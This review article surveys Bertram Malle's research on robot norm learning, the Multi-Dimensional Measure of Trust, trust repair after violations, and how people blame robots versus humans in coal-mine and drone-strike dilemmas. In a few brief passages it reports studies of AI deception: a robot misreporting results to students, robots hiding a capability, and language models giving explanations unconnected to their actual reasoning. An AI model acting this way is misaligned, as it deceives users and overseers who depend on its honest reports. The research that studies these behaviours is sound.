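- **Approval and disapproval** reveal how strong a norm is. But people seldom praise anyone for merely complying, and disapproval usually comes only after a violation.

The machine-learning methods that Malle and colleagues reviewed in 2019 used only part of this evidence. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program infers what people value from what they do. A program that learned this way in a classroom might infer that the teacher keeps breaking the rules, because it wouldn't have the information that teachers and students follow different ones. On a hospital ward, a robot learning by trial and error could harm patients. Most of these methods also didn't represent norms explicitly, so the machine couldn't report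 which norm it was following or detect that two norms conflicted.

In 2019, Malle and colleagues concluded that designers should give a robot a starting set of norms and let it learn the rest from the people around it. Malle had put more emphasis on learning in 2015, when he wrote that advanced social robots might have to be "raised, not programmed", though he assumed they would start with some guiding norms. The 2019 position is more practical, but it makes the choice of starting norms important. Malle and colleagues leave that choice to science, which can identify a community's norms but can't determine whether a robot should adopt the bad ones.

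Since 2022 Malle has worked with Vivienne Chi to study how people teach robots, including whether they prefer to instruct a robot or to evaluate what it does. In a 2025 talk, *Could Generative Language Models Have Moral Trustworthiness?*, Malle reported that the teachers' trust closely followed the robot's performance. Their trust responded to how the robot had just done, its record so far and the difficulty of the task. In a 2025 conference paper, Chi and Malle add that the method of teaching shapes what people expect of a robot, while its performance determines how far they trust it. This is encouraging, since teachers who trusted every robot equally would be poor judges of when to let one work alone.

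### Performance trust and moral trust

To study changes in trust, Malle and Daniel Ullman developed the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT), a questionnaire that separates trust in an agent's performance from trust in its moral qualities. A patient might trust a robot nurse to measure a dose exactly but doubt that it would tell her the truth.

*Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* (Malle and Ullman, 2023) describes how Malle and Ullman arrived at the dimensions. They began with 62 words and phrases and asked people whether each was closer to trust in an agent's capacity or to personal trust. They expected two dimensions, but the ratings suggested four, which they called capable, reliable, ethical and sincere. Research on trust between people suggested that benevolence was missing, so Ullman ran a new sorting study for his dissertation. He gave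 92 people 41 terms, including several about kindness, to sort into two to six unlabeled groups. Although fewer groups would have been less work, 74% made at least four. The participants then named their groups, and the most common names matched the four earlier dimensions and benevolence.

The second version of the questionnaire has four items for each dimension, as listed in *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024), which used it with the small humanoid robot Nao:

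| Kind of trust | Dimension | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Reliable | reliable, predictable, dependable, consistent |
| Performance | Competent | competent, skilled, capable, meticulous |
| Moral | Ethical | ethical, principled, moral, has integrity |
| Moral | Transparent | transparent, genuine, sincere, candid |
| Moral | Benevolent | benevolent, kind, considerate, has goodwill |

People can also answer "does not fit" when a quality such as integrity doesn't seem to apply to a robot, such as a vacuum cleaner. In Malle's studies, about 20% of people decline to judge robots on moral trustworthiness, and they do so more often for simpler robots.

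The sorting study is good evidence about how people group words, but weaker evidence that they distinguish five kinds of trust when they judge a particular robot. Benevolence appeared as a dimension only after Ullman added words for it. When people rate an actual agent, the subscales often correlate above .50, and statistical analysis usually finds only two factors, performance and moral trust. Malle and Ullman acknowledge this but point out that correlated scales can still respond to different things. In Ullman's final study, information about an agent's kindness changed the benevolence ratings more than any others.

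*Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2024) also questions whether Ullman and Malle's validation shows how the questionnaire works when people deal with a robot themselves, since participants only read sentences about a robot's behavior. Chi and Malle's teaching studies partly answer this doubt, because they measured trust repeatedly as people taught a robot.

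The division into moral trust and performance trust has better support. *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025), a study of how robots can repair trust, found that breaches of integrity mainly reduced moral trust, while failures of competence affected performance trust. An online experiment by Starr and colleagues shows why it is useful to measure the two separately. Participants read about a repairman who must decide whether to divert a runaway train and asks a human or robot assistant for advice. On a scale from 0 to 7, the human assistant averaged 4.55 for moral trust and the robot 3.66, but the two did not differ overall in performance trust. With all the items combined, the averages were 4.49 and 4.08, a difference that was inconclusive by the researchers' own standard. The researchers had excluded the 39% of participants in the robot condition who rejected a robot as a target of blame, so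 the gap in moral trust appeared even among people willing to treat a robot as a moral agent.

### Giving reasons after a violation

If the robot nurse gives the extra morphine when the doctor would have refused it, the robot may lose the doctor's trust. In a 2025 article in *Scientific Reports*, Elizabeth Phillips and Malle concluded that a justification can restore trust in a robot even when people disagree with its moral decision. Malle reported the same for humans in his 2025 talk. If this holds up, a robot could keep people's trust without sharing all their moral views.

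*Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025) reports less hopeful results. When a partner explained that a violation was an error, people's trust recovered on every dimension. When the partner explained that it was a choice, people regained confidence in its ability but not in its benevolence or integrity. People responded similarly to human and robot partners. In Malle's terms, excuses worked better than reasons. These results might be reconciled with the more hopeful ones if reasons restore moral trust only when they appeal to a norm the other person accepts, even one that person would have ranked lower. For example, a doctor might accept "she was in severe pain" but not "I judged it best".

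Some violations may be very hard to justify. *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, a 2024 study that Malle co-wrote, included cases in which a robot hides a capability. People offered the fewest justifications for this kind of deception and were most likely to also hold someone besides the robot responsible.

### Could a language model be trustworthy?

Malle's 2025 talk was mainly about large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots. He asked whether it makes sense to treat a language model as an agent that can be trustworthy, which moral attributes it should have if so, and what it would take to design a model that actually has them.

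On the first question, Malle thinks the critical point is whether people treat language models this way. He proposes to study when they do, for example by varying a model's style, empathic language, training history or owner. This makes the question answerable, but it is a question about users. Empathic language might win people's trust whether or not the model deserves it, so his answers to the other two questions matter a great deal.

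For the second he proposes the three moral dimensions of the MDMT, and for the third he lists what each would require. An ethical model would need norm competence, which means representing graded norms for particular communities and contexts and updating them from feedback. A transparent one would have to monitor and explain itself and be truthful. A benevolent one would need social manners, an understanding of people's goals and perspectives, and empathy. Malle wrote only "LLMs???" below this list on his slide.

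Language models can state norms and discuss conflicts between them in ordinary language, a requirement that most of the learning methods Malle reviewed in 2019 did not meet. Transparency is more difficult. In 2015 he wrote that an agent can explain its actions truthfully only if it has access to the reasoning that led to them and remembers it accurately. A language model can produce a plausible reason for an answer even if that reason played no part in producing it.

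Malle's slides also sketch a different design, based on behavior trees, which are explicit branching plans that determine which action a robot tries first in a given situation. In a project under way at the time of the talk, human teachers were refining such trees by adding actions and changing their priority. A language model's priorities are spread across its numerical weights, so a teacher can't simply read and reorder them.

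## How people blame robots

Malle's design proposal assumes that people will hold a robot to norms and blame it for breaking them. That depends first on whether they see the robot as an agent, something that acts for reasons.

### Reasons and robots

In 2019 Malle and Maartje de Graaf, a human-robot interaction researcher at Utrecht University, published a study of how people explain robot behavior. According to Malle's later summary, people give reasons for what a robot does, as they would for a person. But they prefer to cite beliefs rather than desires, and they are less likely to state outright that the robot thinks or wants something. If a delivery robot turned around in a corridor, people would more readily say "the door was locked" than "it wanted to find another way". People show the same tendencies when explaining their own actions, but with a robot the reason may be that they hesitate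 to say a machine wants anything.

When people talk about a robot's reasons, they may mean it as more than a figure of speech. *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, by Thellman and de Graaf, describes an experiment in which 155 people watched a video of a human trying to trick a Pepper robot by moving a ball from one cup to another while the robot looked away. 19% of the viewers explained the robot's behavior by its belief that the human was deceiving it, although robots of this kind arguably can't reason about other minds. These viewers were also less willing to accept unfair offers from the robot in a negotiation task.

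Blame requires that a robot could have chosen differently, in addition to acting for reasons. In his 2025 talk, Malle put the share of people who accept robots and AI as targets of blame at 70%. His group estimates such figures from participants' written explanations of their judgments, which a program and human readers check for remarks such as "it's a machine" or "merely programmed". The share who object this way has ranged from 16% in a Japanese sample to 51% for a military drone, so the 70% figure depends a good deal on the machine and the participants. It may also be too high, because participants who find the question silly but answer it anyway are counted as accepting the robot.

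An in-person experiment, described in Live Science's *Humans Willing to Blame Robots for Causing Harm*, produced a similar figure. A robot named Robovie misreported how many items students had found in a scavenger hunt, which cost them a $20 prize. Most students argued with it. About 65% of the 40 students held Robovie at least somewhat accountable for lying, and as a group they held it less accountable than a human but more accountable than a vending machine.

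### The coal-mine dilemma

In *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) were the first to directly compare people's moral judgments about humans and robots, in two online experiments with 316 participants in total. They adapted the trolley problem, a philosophers' puzzle about whether to kill one person to save several. In their story, a repairman or an "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot" is inspecting the rails in a coal mine and notices a train with no brakes. If the train stays on course, it will hit a wall and kill the four miners on board. The repairman or robot can save them by switching the train to a side rail, but it will then kill a single miner working there with a headset on.

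In the four versions of the story, the agent was either a human or a robot and either diverted the train or did not. Across the two experiments, Malle and colleagues first asked people whether diverting the train was permissible. After revealing the agent's decision, they asked whether it was morally wrong and how much blame the agent deserved, on a slider from 0 to 100.

Somewhat more people found it permissible for the robot to divert the train than for the human to do so. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, later reanalyzed the data of 127 participants and found figures of 73.5% for the robot and 65.4% for the human, a difference that chance could easily produce. The judgments of wrongness differed far more. Scheutz and Malle, in *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, report that 49% thought the human was wrong to divert the train and 15% thought he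 was wrong not to. For the robot, 13% thought it was wrong to divert the train and 30% thought it was wrong not to. Blame for the human averaged 60 if he diverted the train and 12 if he did not. For the robot, the averages were 40 and 29.

This was the original human-robot asymmetry, the finding that people judge a human and a robot differently for the same choice in the same dilemma. Malle and colleagues interpreted it as a difference in norms, with people expecting a robot more strongly than a human to sacrifice one person for the good of many. But people blamed the robot, like the human, more for diverting the train than for refraining. Malle and Scheutz wrote a year later that people blame robots more for inaction than for action, which is a stronger claim than these averages support.

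The effect also depended on wording. Scheutz and Malle gave 199 people a version in which the single miner's body is what slows the train, so that his death is the means of saving the others and not a side effect. The difference between human and robot disappeared. Averaged over both agents, blame was 41.6 for diverting the train and 21.5 for refraining. Scheutz and Malle suggest that people may have the same expectations of humans and robots about killing someone as a means. They also concede that the new story emphasized saving lives more.

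The wording of their story may explain the result just as well as the distinction between means and side effects does. The story had the agent direct the train "toward the single miner", and in a 2016 experiment that phrase alone removed the asymmetry, with no change to the miner's role.

### Mechanical and humanoid robots

Readers of a written story have to imagine the robot for themselves. *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (2016), which Malle and Scheutz wrote with Jodi Forlizzi of Carnegie Mellon University and John Voiklis of Brown, added drawings. Participants saw a human, a humanoid robot, a mechanical robot or a stationary AI that watched the mine through cameras. The text was identical for the two robots.

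In the first experiment, 633 people blamed the mechanical robot more for not diverting the train than for diverting it. They blamed the human, the humanoid robot and the AI more for diverting it. A second experiment, with 941 people, did not reproduce this difference between the human and the mechanical robot. In the third, 423 people read about an agent who could stop the train by opening a chute. The difference partly returned but was not statistically significant (p = .08). None of the three experiments reproduced the 2015 difference in judgments of wrongness.

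Malle and Scheutz concluded that people show the asymmetry only for mechanical-looking robots, which is a stronger claim than their data support. In the first experiment, the mechanical robot differed significantly from the human and the humanoid robot did not, but the two robots did not differ significantly from each other (p = .11). The AI result also conflicts with the idea that people judge a machine more like a human when it looks more human, because the AI looked least human of all and people still judged it much like the repairman. Malle and Scheutz suspected that participants had no clear picture of an AI and fell back on their general sense of right and wrong.

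Other studies also find that people's image of a machine affects how they judge it, but they disagree on how. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) reports that people judge machines more as they judge humans when they perceive more agency in them (the ability to plan and act), which fits the result for the humanoid robot. In *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, however, people condemned the sacrifice more when a creepy, almost human robot chose it than when a human or an ordinary-looking robot did, so robots that looked more human were not always judged more like humans.

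Researchers can't tell from two drawings which humanlike features are responsible. In 2018 Malle, Elizabeth Phillips and two colleagues introduced the Anthropomorphic roBOT (ABOT) Database, a collection of robots that can be used to break humanlike appearance down into its components.

### Following orders

If people simply wanted robots to save the larger number, they should want it in other settings too. Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz borrowed a dilemma from the film *Eye in the Sky* for *AI in the Sky*, an early report of the drone-strike work they published in 2019. In the dilemma, commanders have approved a missile strike on terrorists who are preparing a suicide bombing, but a child has entered the blast zone. A human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI then launches the strike or cancels it.

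Similar proportions of participants wanted the strike to go ahead whether the decision fell to the pilot (83%), the drone (80%) or the AI (83%). Every agent received more blame for canceling than for launching, but in the first experiment, with 720 people, this gap was larger for the pilot than for the machines. The difference between the gaps was small, at 0.22 standard deviations, and a second experiment comparing the pilot with the AI found a difference of 0.26.

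Here people blamed the human more than the robot for refusing to sacrifice one person, whereas in the coal mine they blamed the robot more. A general preference for utilitarian machines, which do whatever saves the most lives, can't explain both results. Malle and colleagues propose that people see a pilot as bound by a chain of command, so they blame him less if he follows orders and launches, and more if he cancels. People seem to see a machine as less bound by that hierarchy.

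They tested this in a third experiment by changing how independent each agent appeared. When they removed the word "autonomous" from all but the first mention of the drone, the difference between drone and pilot shrank to a nonsignificant 0.11. When they gave the pilot full authority to decide, the extra blame he received for canceling fell from more than 20 points to 8.5, though the evidence for this change was weak (p = .07). Both results are in the predicted direction, but neither is conclusive.

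The drone experiments also excluded an unusually large share of participants. Malle and colleagues removed everyone who denied that the machine could be a moral agent, which was 29% of those who read about the AI and 51% of those who read about the drone. They had no comparable reason to exclude people who read about the human pilot, so the people left in the drone group may have differed from those in the pilot group from the start. Malle and colleagues reply that most of those they excluded gave the machine little or no blame for either decision, so including them would lower the machine's average blame without changing how the two decisions compare. This reply addresses the effect of the excluded people's ratings, but not the possible difference between the people who remained and the pilot group.

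### Japan and the United States

Komatsu and colleagues expected culture to affect norms more than blame. They reasoned that norms vary between communities, while people everywhere judge causes, intentions and reasons in much the same way.

The first experiment used the original coal-mine story with 503 people in Japan. The second used the chute story with 712 Japanese students and 422 American online workers. In the second, 50.6% of the Japanese participants found it permissible for a robot to open the chute, against 39.7% for a human. Americans made no such distinction (54.8% and 56.8%). Japanese participants were also less likely than Americans to reject a robot as a target of moral judgment (18.7% against 25.1%).

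Blame was similar in the two countries, with no sign that nationality changed the asymmetry. This is encouraging, but the American result was not significant by itself, and the two groups also differed in age. The Japanese participants were students with an average age of 21, while the Americans averaged 37.

These are the average blame ratings from the main experiments:

| Experiment | Human acts | Human refrains | Robot acts | Robot refrains |
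|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal mine, 2015 | 60 | 12 | 40 | 29 |
| Train switch with drawings, mechanical robot, 2016 | 47.9 | 27.8 | 24.0 | 31.4 |
| Chute, text only, 2016 | 53.0 | 22.3 | 26.4 | 26.4 |
| Chute with drawings, mechanical robot, 2016 | 49.9 | 32.2 | 33.6 | 38.7 |
| Train switch, Japan, 2021 | 38.3 | 22.0 | 36.3 | 30.4 |
| Chute, Japan and US, 2021 | 41.2 | 14.3 | 42.4 | 23.7 |

People always blame the robot more than the human for refraining, though sometimes by only a few points. Blame for acting has changed more. Until 2016 people blamed the robot much less than the human for sacrificing the miner, but by 2021 they blamed both about equally.

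Part of this change may come from the 2021 averages leaving out people who reject robots as targets of blame. The 2016 averages include them, and many had set the slider to zero. Leaving them out should raise the robot's average blame for both decisions, which would close the gap for acting and widen the one for refraining.

### What remained by 2025

Malle, Scheutz and five colleagues brought the evidence together in a 2025 article in *Cognition*, "People's judgments of humans and robots in a classic moral dilemma". In a talk that year, Malle summarized the finding more narrowly than in 2015, saying that people blame a robot more for inaction. The supposed difference in norms has mostly disappeared, at least among Americans. Komatsu and colleagues cite a series of American studies with more than 3,000 participants in which the asymmetry averaged 0.25 standard deviations, a small effect,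 which helps explain why single experiments sometimes missed it. The asymmetry was about twice as large (0.53) among participants in the 2021 chute experiment who had found the sacrifice permissible and then learned that the agent refrained. Refraining came closest to breaking a norm for these participants.

In his slides, Malle gives the same one-word possible explanation for both the coal mine and the drone strike, "mindblind". He appears to mean that people put themselves in a human's position but have trouble doing so with a robot, so they see only its decision. They can imagine the repairman's dread of killing someone, and they forgive him for hesitating. They can also imagine what the pilot owes his commanders, and they blame him for disobeying.

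This explanation is simpler than one with two separate sets of norms. But imagining the agent's mind lowers blame in one story and raises it in the other, so researchers can't use the explanation to predict blame until they have measured what people imagine. The reasons that participants write down after each judgment might show this.

### Studies that disagree

Several research groups have found a different asymmetry or none. *Innocence over utilitarianism*, a series of experiments with 3,752 participants, removed the option of doing nothing and made an agent choose between rescuing one innocent accident victim and rescuing two people who had caused the accident. People judged a robot more favorably for saving the innocent one, and a web survey of about 19,000 people produced the same pattern. The miners in Malle's story are all equally innocent, so it could not have revealed this preference.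 The result contradicts the popular reading that people want robots only to count lives, but it doesn't contradict the finding that people blame robots for inaction.

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, found similar judgments of wrongness and blame for a human, a group and a robot in an experiment with 513 people. This can be reconciled with Malle's results, because his asymmetry concerns how blame shifts between two decisions, and two agents can receive equal blame on average even if their blame shifts differently. With its participants divided among three kinds of agent, the experiment could also easily have missed a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation.

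Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, challenge Malle more directly. In their first two studies, people blamed agents who broke a norm more than agents who followed one, whether the agent was a human or a machine. Meier and colleagues conclude that people hold machines to the same moral standards once they see them as autonomous. One explanation for the disagreement is that a plain violation leaves little to excuse. In a dilemma, either choice breaks a norm, so blame depends on how well people can imagine the agent's reasons, which Malle expects to differ between humans and robots. If he is right, the asymmetry in blame should appear only when the choice is hard. The obvious test would be to vary the difficulty of the choice while keeping everything else the same, but none of these studies did so.

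The wording of a story can matter as much as the events in it. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* examined stories about actions with good or bad consequences. With the original descriptions, people rated a human's action as more intentional when the consequences were bad. When the researchers removed language about mental states and clarified the question about responsibility, people rated both humans' and robots' actions as more intentional when the consequences were good. Malle's coal-mine story has the robot "recognize" the danger and "decide" what to do, so it already describes the robot as having a mind when people are asked to judge it.

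Researchers also ask different questions. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* contrasts Malle's results with those of Bigman and Gray, who found that people dislike machines making life-and-death decisions at all. Someone could dislike this and still think a robot already at the switch should save the four miners.

### From stories to real machines

All the dilemma experiments used vignettes, which let researchers change one word and hold everything else constant. Participants are also told that the robot understood the situation, had exactly two options and chose one, facts that would be in dispute after a real accident. In Malle's theory of blame, people ordinarily have to find out such things for themselves, and with a real system they would depend on technical records and the company's account of what happened.

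The coal mine story also mentions no manufacturer, programmer or mine owner. Some participants blamed the programmers anyway, and Malle's group usually counted them as rejecting the robot as a target of blame and excluded their ratings. With a real robot, these answers would be some of the most informative. Meier and colleagues found in their third study that blaming one agent more meant blaming the other less, whether the other was a human or a machine. If blaming designers also reduces blame for a robot, ratings of a robot that acts alone in a story will overstate how much people would blame it in real life.

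People might also judge the designer and the robot by different standards. A person could blame a robot for letting four miners die and still approve of a company that programs its robots never to kill anyone. Asking only about the robot would miss people's judgment of the company, and courts and regulators would probably care more about that judgment.

Moving a slider has no consequences for a participant, and no participant has lost a relative in the mine. The Robovie experiment came closer to real blame because the students had a grievance, though only over $20. Malle and Scheutz acknowledge that live experiments on life-and-death decisions are impossible and that people's responses will change as they get to know actual robots. Their result for the AI may already be out of date, since many people who had no clear picture of an AI in 2016 now use one at work.
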